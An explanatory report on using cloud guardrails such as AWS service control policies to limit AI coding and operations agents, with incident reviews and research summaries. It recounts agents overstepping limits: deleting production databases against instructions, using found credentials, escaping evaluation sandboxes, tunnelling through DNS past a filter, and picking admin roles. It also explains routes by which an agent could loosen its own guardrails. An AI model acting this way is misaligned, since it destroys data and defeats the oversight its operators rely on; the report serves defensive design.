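Suppose a coding agent has a read-only AWS role but can merge changes into a repository, and a pipeline applies that repository's files with a role that can edit SCPs. The agent's own role passes the test, but step 2 adds the pipeline's role to the list, so the SCPs fail the test.

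An SCP that nobody can edit is still an incomplete guardrail, because it does not cover SQL commands or restrict exempt roles.

The table applies the test to an agent with the broadest role in its own account, subscription, project or cluster:

| Mechanism | Can the agent lift it? |
|---|---|
| AWS service or resource control policy | No, unless it can reach a role that manages organization policies |
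| AWS permissions boundary | Yes, unless an explicit deny prevents it |
| AWS service quota | It can request an increase, unless an SCP denies that |
| Azure resource lock | Yes |
| Azure Policy assigned to a management group | No, unless it also has a role at that level |
| Google Cloud deny or organization policy on a folder or the organization | No, unless it also has a role at that level |
| Google Cloud principal access boundary policy | Only if it can edit the policy or its binding |
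| Google Cloud project lien | Yes, by default |
| Kubernetes policy created through the API | Yes |
| Kubernetes policy on disk | Only if it can reach the files on the control-plane machines |

AWS's Greenlight service enforces rules about agents' behavior with an engine outside the agent's operating environment, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent*. The separate engine stops the agent from tampering with the check, but someone still has to decide who may edit the rules.

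### Separation of duties

On AWS, only the management account can edit SCPs unless the company delegates the task. SCPs do not apply inside that account, so an agent there could change every other account's limits without facing any organization-level limit. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* therefore recommends keeping workloads out of it and using it only for tasks no other account can perform. It also recommends reviewing, monthly or quarterly, who has access to the account's email address, password, phone number and second sign-in factor. Agents should be kept out for the same reason, including a coding assistant on the laptop of an administrator who is signed in to the management account.

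The management account can also administer member accounts created through AWS Organizations, because AWS adds a role with AdministratorAccess to each one that the management account can use, according to the data company CloudQuery. An agent with a broad role in the management account could remove an SCP and then use the member account's administrator role to delete what the SCP had protected.

To reduce the need to sign in to the management account, a company can delegate policy management to a member account. The cloud security company Wiz explains that the delegation can be narrow. For example, one account might edit the SCP on one organizational unit while another manages backup policies. Wiz advises against letting every account edit its own SCPs, because that would defeat their purpose. AWS recommends delegating only the minimum actions needed.

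Delegation creates another account that can edit guardrails, so agents and workloads should stay out of that one too. Delegation is still an improvement because SCPs apply in the delegated account, unlike in the management account. The central team can attach an SCP that denies policy changes to every role in the delegated account except one. The delegation should exclude that SCP, or the exempt role could remove it. The permission to change the delegation, `organizations:PutResourcePolicy`, should stay in the management account.

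On Azure and Google Cloud, separation of duties means giving agents roles only below the level where the central team assigns its policies.

### The repository that holds the policies

Many companies keep their policies in a Git repository and let a pipeline apply each merged change. The repository gives them a history of changes and a place to review them, but anyone who can merge changes can edit the guardrails, even without AWS permission to do so.

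A harmful change can look trivial. If an agent simplifies an exemption from `role/ProdPipeline` to `role/Prod*`, the deny rule no longer applies to any role whose name begins with "Prod", including any the agent creates later.

A few rules for the repository prevent an agent from loosening its own limits:

- Policies live in a separate repository from application code, so an agent can merge code without being able to merge policies.
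- A member of the central team approves every change, and approval from another agent does not count.
- The agent cannot use an approver's login.
- The same review covers the pipeline's own code, and agents cannot change the repository's protection settings.
- AWS accepts the pipeline's role only for runs from the protected branch.

An agent can still draft policy changes under these rules. It may do that well, since much of the work is looking up action names.

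### Rules that protect the guardrails

An administrator inside a member account cannot edit the SCPs that apply to it, but may be able to escape them by taking the account out of the organization. AWS now attaches an SCP to the root of any organization that a customer creates in the web console after 10 July 2026. This SCP stops member accounts from leaving the organization or closing themselves. Administrators of older organizations, and of those created with a script or command-line tool, have to add it themselves. The management account can edit this SCP and can still remove member accounts.

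AWS goes further in its limited-release service with spending limits, where it runs the organization for the customer and calls the accounts projects. The service was still open only to some customers in early October 2026. One of its SCPs, which AWS says cannot be changed, denies four actions to every user in a project:

- `account:CloseAccount` would close the account.
- `organizations:LeaveOrganization` would take the account out of the organization.
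- `organizations:AcceptHandshake` would accept an invitation, for example to join another organization.
- `sso:CreateInstance` would set up a separate instance of AWS's sign-in service.

A second SCP stops users from changing notification settings and alternate contacts, so an agent in the project cannot redirect those warnings.

These policies meet the central condition unusually well, since no role inside a project can edit them. But the customer can end the arrangement by activating AWS's advanced features, which cannot be undone. AWS then gives the customer the management account and the right to edit SCPs, and removes any spend limit. The first SCP stays attached, but the customer's administrators can now edit it. AWS's *Remove organization policies* describes the activation steps, which require the owner's sign-in and access to an email address for verification. An agent that controls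 the owner's browser and mailbox might be able to complete them.

Permissions boundaries need protection within the account. A team can deny their removal and also control role names. In AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary*, developers can create roles only through CloudFormation and only with names that start with `app/`, and a boundary stops them from gaining further permissions. The prefix also prevents a developer's agent from creating a role that shares its name with one an SCP exempts.

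### Testing before enforcement

A team can try some guardrails without enforcing them. Kubernetes has the Audit action, Azure can evaluate a policy assignment with enforcement switched off, and Google Cloud has a dry-run mode for organization policies that logs violations. SCPs have no such mode, according to LocalStack, which sells software that imitates AWS on a developer's computer. LocalStack also says AWS's policy simulator cannot test SCPs that contain conditions. The simulator could therefore handle an unconditional ban on deleting databases, but not a region limit, a tag exception or a deny that applies only to requests through an MCP server.

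Administrators have several partial substitutes, each suited to a different kind of mistake.

AWS News Feed (2025), a digest of AWS announcements, reports that AWS recommends IAM Access Analyzer for validating SCPs. The tool can automatically detect faulty syntax and nonexistent action names. It can also compare two versions of an IAM policy and determine whether the new one grants additional access. A pipeline could run this comparison on every proposed change to a permissions boundary and stop any that widens it. The tool cannot detect a dangerous action that the author forgot to block.

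To help predict which legitimate work a new deny would block, a team can search CloudTrail for past requests that the deny would have refused. Turbot's *Simulate and test AWS SCPs* (2025) announced a simulator that tests policies against recorded activity. It says that teams leave a preventive policy in draft when they cannot predict its effects, which is believable even though Turbot sells the tool. Past records do not include recovery procedures that nobody has needed yet, and they lack data events unless the team logs them.

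An emulator lets a team send real requests without risking a real account. LocalStack's June 2026 release can evaluate SCPs, so an engineer can build a throwaway organization and try a policy there. However, some AWS services treat SCPs differently (one SCP protected tags on EC2 but not on SQS), and an emulator may not reproduce those differences.

The final test therefore has to take place on AWS. AWS strongly recommends against attaching an untested SCP to the root, and suggests creating an organizational unit and moving accounts into it one at a time or in small numbers. A rollout could go like this:

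1. Attach the SCP to a test unit that contains one disposable account.
2. Try the forbidden actions there, then run the normal deployment and recovery procedures.
3. Extend the SCP to a few development accounts and wait long enough for weekly and monthly jobs to run.
4. Extend it to a few production accounts, and then to the whole Production unit.

Moving a running account to a new unit is risky because the account loses the old unit's SCPs and inherits the new unit's. Securosis' *Give Your Account a Security Blanket with SCPs* advises checking every SCP on the new branch first. For production accounts, attaching the new SCP directly to each account avoids the move.

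### Testing afterwards

A guardrail can stop working without anyone editing it, as happened when AWS retired the `aws-mcp` permissions that some companies had denied. A tester can catch this kind of failure by periodically sending a forbidden request from a safe account and checking that AWS refuses it.

Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, published a worked example in July 2026. It created the SCP that stops accounts from leaving, attached it to an organization's root, switched to a member account and ran the command to leave. The test was realistic, but a faulty SCP might have let the account leave, so tests like this need an account that the company can do without.

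For the production SCP, a team could keep a test account in the Production unit with no connection to the other accounts. Four details determine whether the result means anything:

- The test role should have AdministratorAccess. With a narrower role, the request might fail because the role does not allow it, even if the SCP no longer works.
- Each request should target a real, disposable resource, since a service may report a missing resource before it reports a refusal. For many EC2 actions, a dry-run option checks permissions without carrying out the request.
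- The script should read the error. AWS's message often names the type of policy that caused the refusal.
- The tests should use every route open to an agent, including the command line and any MCP server.

The script should also make a few requests that ought to succeed, because an SCP that blocks everything would pass all the other tests.

Between tests, alerts can show when a guardrail blocks a request or someone changes the guardrail. CloudTrail records refused requests, with the same exception for data events. A single refusal often means only that an engineer or an agent did not know the rule. Repeated refusals of destructive actions deserve attention, especially if they are followed by a request to change a tag, role or policy.

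Policy changes are rarer, so a team can review every one. On AWS, the actions to watch include `AttachPolicy`, `DetachPolicy`, `UpdatePolicy`, `DisablePolicyType`, `PutResourcePolicy` and `MoveAccount`, all in AWS Organizations. `MoveAccount` is included because moving an account to another unit changes which SCPs apply to it. The team should compare each change with the repository, since a change with no matching merge was made outside it. Alerts should go through an account that agents cannot reach. They arrive after the change, so they can shorten a gap in protection but cannot prevent it.

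### Drift

A guardrail that worked when its author tested it can lose coverage as the cloud and the company change.

New services and actions are one cause of gaps in deny lists, and even AWS has trouble keeping its own lists complete. The SCPs that block new resources near a project's spend limit list more than 100 actions, including several that create or restore databases, but not `rds:CreateDBInstanceReadReplica`, which starts another database server as a copy of an existing one. That may leave a way to add costs until AWS pauses the project at the limit.

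Declarative policies, another type of AWS organization policy, avoid the problem for some settings. An administrator specifies the setting a service must keep, and AWS maintains it even when the service gains new features or operations. These policies first covered servers, their disks and private networks. They now cover more services, according to Towards the Cloud, a consultant's guide. They control how a service is set up, so they cannot replace a general ban on deletions.

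A deny statement stops working when AWS renames or retires the action it lists. Validation with Access Analyzer may find a name that no longer exists, but only a test request will show that AWS has stopped checking a permission whose name is still valid.

Exceptions also outlast their purpose. Since November 2024, AWS Control Tower has let customers exempt principals and resources from its ready-made preventive controls (AWS, 2024). This makes exceptions quick to create, but someone still has to remove them. An exemption for a deleted role is particularly risky, because an agent may be able to re-create the role and regain the exemption. Recording an owner and an end date for each exception makes regular review possible, and a date condition can end some exceptions automatically.

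AWS places a new member account directly under the root, so an SCP on the Production unit does not cover the account until someone moves it into that unit. Comparing the account list with the intended structure each week would find such accounts.

### When a guardrail causes an outage

Securosis writes, "Service Control Policies break things. That's their job." A faulty SCP can affect every account below it at once. For example, if an administrator misspells the name of the deployment pipeline's exempt role, the pipeline loses its exemption throughout production, perhaps while engineers are trying to repair something else.

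Finding the cause of a failure can take time. LocalStack describes engineers decoding an error message and then searching through the organization's SCPs by hand. If the failure began soon after a policy change, the alert for that change points to the likely cause.

An administrator in the management account makes the repair by detaching the SCP or restoring its previous text from the repository. SCPs cannot lock administrators out of that account, but they can lock out a delegated administrator, so a company that delegates policy management still needs emergency access to the management account. AWS advises that recovering this access should not depend on any one person. Agents must not be able to obtain the emergency credentials, even an operations agent helping with the outage, because it may correctly conclude that removing the guardrail would restore service.

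An administrator can end the outage by disabling SCPs for the whole organization, but this detaches every SCP from every unit and account. When the administrator enables SCPs again, AWS attaches only FullAWSAccess, and someone has to reattach the rest by hand. The repository should therefore record where each policy is attached as well as its text.

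## What do incidents and studies show about how well guardrails hold?

The published evidence consists of incident reports, vendors' counts of incidents, surveys of how companies configure their clouds, and a few experiments. None of it directly measures how often a cloud guardrail stops an AI agent. No arXiv preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to test agents against live SCPs or permissions boundaries.

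Incident reports are also biased toward failures. When an agent deletes a company's database, customers notice and reporters write about it, but if an SCP blocks the request, the only trace may be an error in a log. Incidents can therefore show which harmful requests a guardrail might have covered, but not how often guardrails succeed.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where engineers test changes. The agent ran in the Cursor code editor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

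The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored in it.

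The Cursor agent that deleted a startup's database almost certainly used a Railway token. Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, both published the same command, which used a Railway token and went to Railway's own web address. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes instead that the agent found an AWS key, in which case an SCP might have refused the request. Smith's article is about a security vendor whose product, according to Smith, would have blocked the request before it reached AWS.

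Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the one the agent used covered the whole account. He doesn't describe tokens limited to particular operations, so even a token for a single environment might have allowed the agent to delete volumes there.

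This request didn't go to AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, so none of their guardrails could have blocked it. Railway has its own organization-level Guardrails feature, but at the time its two rules only restricted public web addresses and public network connections.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data and keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. Railway also changed its API so that customers can undo any deletion within 48 hours. This delay is a guardrail because it applies whatever the token permits.

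If PocketOS had kept the database on Amazon RDS under an SCP that denies `rds:DeleteDB*`, AWS would have refused the deletion even if the agent had found an AWS administrator's key. But if the company had run the database on its own virtual server, the agent could have used that key to detach and delete the disk, because the SCP doesn't cover `ec2:DeleteVolume`. Both outcomes are inferences from how AWS evaluates policies.

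### Other cases, and where the requests went

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, lost a production database while building a product with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding service. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent 11 times not to change anything. The agent concluded that re-creating the tables was the cleanest fix and destroyed more than 1,200 records.

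Programs normally re-create tables with SQL commands, which bypass the cloud's control plane. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply made the same distinction, saying the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a volume through Railway's API and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event.

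The third case happened on a developer's own computer. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the file history needed to recover them. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so its details are uncertain.

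A fourth case is a near miss at Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes in about 2,000 Kubernetes pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to check the agent's actions and block risky ones, flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic gives this as an example of its own product working.

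The table also includes the Kiro interruption, as retold by Docker, a container software company. In that account, the agent had the engineer's operator-level access. The last two columns are inferences, since nobody has rerun these incidents with different controls.

| Case | Where the harmful request went | Inference: could an organization's guardrail have refused it? | Inference: what else might have limited the damage? |
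|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Probably AWS's control plane | Probably, if an SCP or boundary denied the deletions involved | A narrower role |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway's API | No, because Railway's feature had no rule against deletion | A token limited to staging, or the 48-hour delay that Railway added later |
| Replit | Probably the database server | No, if the agent used SQL | A database login that cannot drop tables |
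| Local files | The developer's own operating system | No, because no cloud request took place | A sandbox containing only the copies, and a remote backup |
| Anthropic's cluster, near miss | Containers, and probably the cluster's API server | Partly: an admission policy could refuse deletions but could not inspect commands inside a container | A role that cannot open a shell in those pods |

The Kiro request was probably the only one that an SCP or a permissions boundary could have directly restricted. Five well-documented cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can do serious damage without sending its harmful request to a major cloud's API.

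SCPs are more relevant to another near miss that Anthropic describes. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. If the classifier had missed it and the account had been an AWS member account, the organization's SCPs would still have applied to the new administrator.

### Counts of incidents

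The largest count comes from the data security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They verified 344 as relevant to companies and found that 188 of these involved direct harm without an outside attacker. An AI model sorted the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

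The 188 cases are a poor basis for estimating how much guardrails could help. The report's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and the report gives no reason for the difference. The categories also mix very different events. Service disruptions include robotaxis that stopped in traffic, and the 65 deletions include local files, code history, databases and cloud resources. The deletions are the most relevant cases, but the report doesn't give the number that went through a cloud's control plane.

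Individual entries can also be wrong. The report says PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, whereas Railway says it recovered everything.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to wider use of coding agents, but more press attention could also have contributed. Without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can calculate whether each one became more dangerous. They also believe that companies conceal many incidents, which is plausible, although Cyera sells products meant to prevent them.

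Adversa AI, another security vendor, made a smaller count and found nine public cases over fourteen months where a coding agent destroyed data. It estimates that users had switched off the safety settings in about half of them. In some of the others, the agent's permission prompts were on.

### How many organizations use these controls

For *State of Cloud Security* (2026), Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, analyzed data from thousands of its customers in September 2026. Of those on AWS, 96 percent used AWS Organizations, so nearly all of them had the structure that SCPs require.

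The study then looked at data perimeters, which are policies that allow access only from trusted accounts or networks. It measured them among organizations with at least one storage bucket, private network endpoint, SCP or RCP:

| Where the data perimeter is set | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on S3 buckets | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private network endpoints | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
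| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 40% | 55% |

Datadog's 2.3 percent figure counts only organizations with an SCP that contains one of a set of context keys identifying accounts, organizations or networks. The share with any SCP in force is probably much higher, because a plain ban on deleting databases or a region limit contains none of these keys. The figures do show that companies usually set protections based on these keys on one resource at a time, where an agent with an administrator role in the account may be able to rewrite them.

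The share of organizations running virtual servers in the management account, where service control policies (SCPs) do not apply, rose from 9 to 14 percent in a year.

Old credentials are also common. The share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old grew from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. An agent that searches a laptop for credentials, as the one at PocketOS did, could find a key its owner has forgotten.

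### What experiments have measured

The closest experiment to a test of cloud guardrails used limits in the operating system. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

1. The open policy gave the agent full administrator (root) rights on the machine, free network access and permission to write anywhere.
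2. The second policy removed only the root rights.
3. The strict policy also allowed connections only to listed addresses, and made files read-only outside a small workspace.

Linux enforced these limits on the agent and on every program it started. The researchers did not tell the agents about the rules, so an agent discovered a limit only when something failed.

All 12 agents solved fewer tasks under the strict policy and cost more to run. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. That of xAI's Grok 4.5 fell the least, from 82.0 to 74.9 percent, but its cost rose by 167 percent. Some agents retried a blocked action, some looked for another way and some gave up. Most of the extra failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and few runs stopped early.

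Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the strict policy prohibited. Errors in the benchmark's automatic grading also made the losses look slightly larger than they were. The authors caution against ranking the agents because there were only three attempts per task.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the overhead of enforced limits, but not how often agents escape them. The results matter for cloud guardrails because blocking a harmful request can also send an agent into a long, expensive search for alternatives. Telling the agent about the rule beforehand might reduce the waste, but the study didn't test that.

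*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon (2026)* gives agents simulated business systems, including AWS. A gateway passes on requests that read data, but blocks and records those that might change it. The graders then treat each blocked request as if it had succeeded. The benchmark therefore shows what agents would do if nothing stopped them, but doesn't test whether a real policy would stop them. A company could use a similar gateway to collect the changes an agent attempts and check them against its own deny list.

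*KedgeFlow (2026)* proposes a control system for company agents and reports 12 tests in which a script plays a compromised agent. The system refused forged authorizations, but it approved a harmful action when the researchers deliberately gave it a permissive policy, because even reliable enforcement can't correct a policy that allows the wrong thing.

*ARBITER (2026)* studies an agent that repairs Kubernetes applications. Fixed safety checks allowed 77 of the agent's 78 recorded plans and refused one that exceeded a limit. A reader would need to know how many of the plans were harmful to tell whether the agent was careful or the limits were loose.

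Two further papers propose designs that use platform guardrails directly. *Sovereign Execution Broker (2026)* uses SCPs to deny risky changes unless they come through a trusted intermediary's role or session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator (2026)* applies admission policies to agents' service accounts. It argues from the design, without measurements, that the policies still hold when an agent bypasses its tools and calls the cluster's API with a stolen token.

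### An experiment on approval prompts

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's commands. Anthropic tested this safeguard in a study it published on 7 August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior the vendor was measuring.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

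In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

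Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells the product that the classifier runs in and was about to make auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so an engineer in a real production account might read more carefully. But the decline over a session fits a familiar pattern, in which people stop reading a question they have answered dozens of times.

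Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

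Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it still let 11 percent of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could detect a malicious software package that an agent might install as part of an ordinary test. If such a package used the developer's AWS credentials to delete a database, an SCP could still refuse the request, but it would not stop the package from sending local files to an outside server.

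The experiment suggests that a company shouldn't rely on approval prompts alone to prevent permanent damage. An SCP denies the fiftieth matching request just as it denies the first, because nobody has to recognize the danger each time. A classifier, by contrast, can check actions that no SCP covers, such as a local file deletion or an SQL command.

More deliberate review may work better than quick prompts. Anthropic says users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with, but they do seem to read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

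Microsoft reached a similar view with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in production systems. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe the approach in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They still use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and approval for actions that change a system. But they write that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time.

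After a year of running their agent in production, Microsoft's engineers assume that it will eventually do something wrong, either by mistake or because of malicious text in a log. They consider a control unreliable if the agent can inspect or influence the environment where it runs. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the software environment around it, and kept human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. This is the company's account of its own product.

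### Isolation that failed

Limits around an agent can also have gaps that their designers don't notice. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents running two of its models had left an isolated internal evaluation, reached the internet without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smith cites public reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

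OpenAI reported another failure in September. A research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The sandbox's network filter didn't cover that route, according to *Tracekit Box (2026)*, a paper on isolating agents.

SCPs would probably not have prevented either contact, because they do not cover general internet traffic.

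*guardscope (2026)* offers a way to find gaps in a control's coverage. A control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. The method first analyzes the control's source code to predict which of 15 possible routes it covers. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions and compares the control's record with the operating system kernel's record. An action that appears only in the kernel's record has bypassed the control.

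Davidovich and colleagues used a simpler check in their experiment. Automated probes tested every restriction before each run, and the run did not start if any was inactive.
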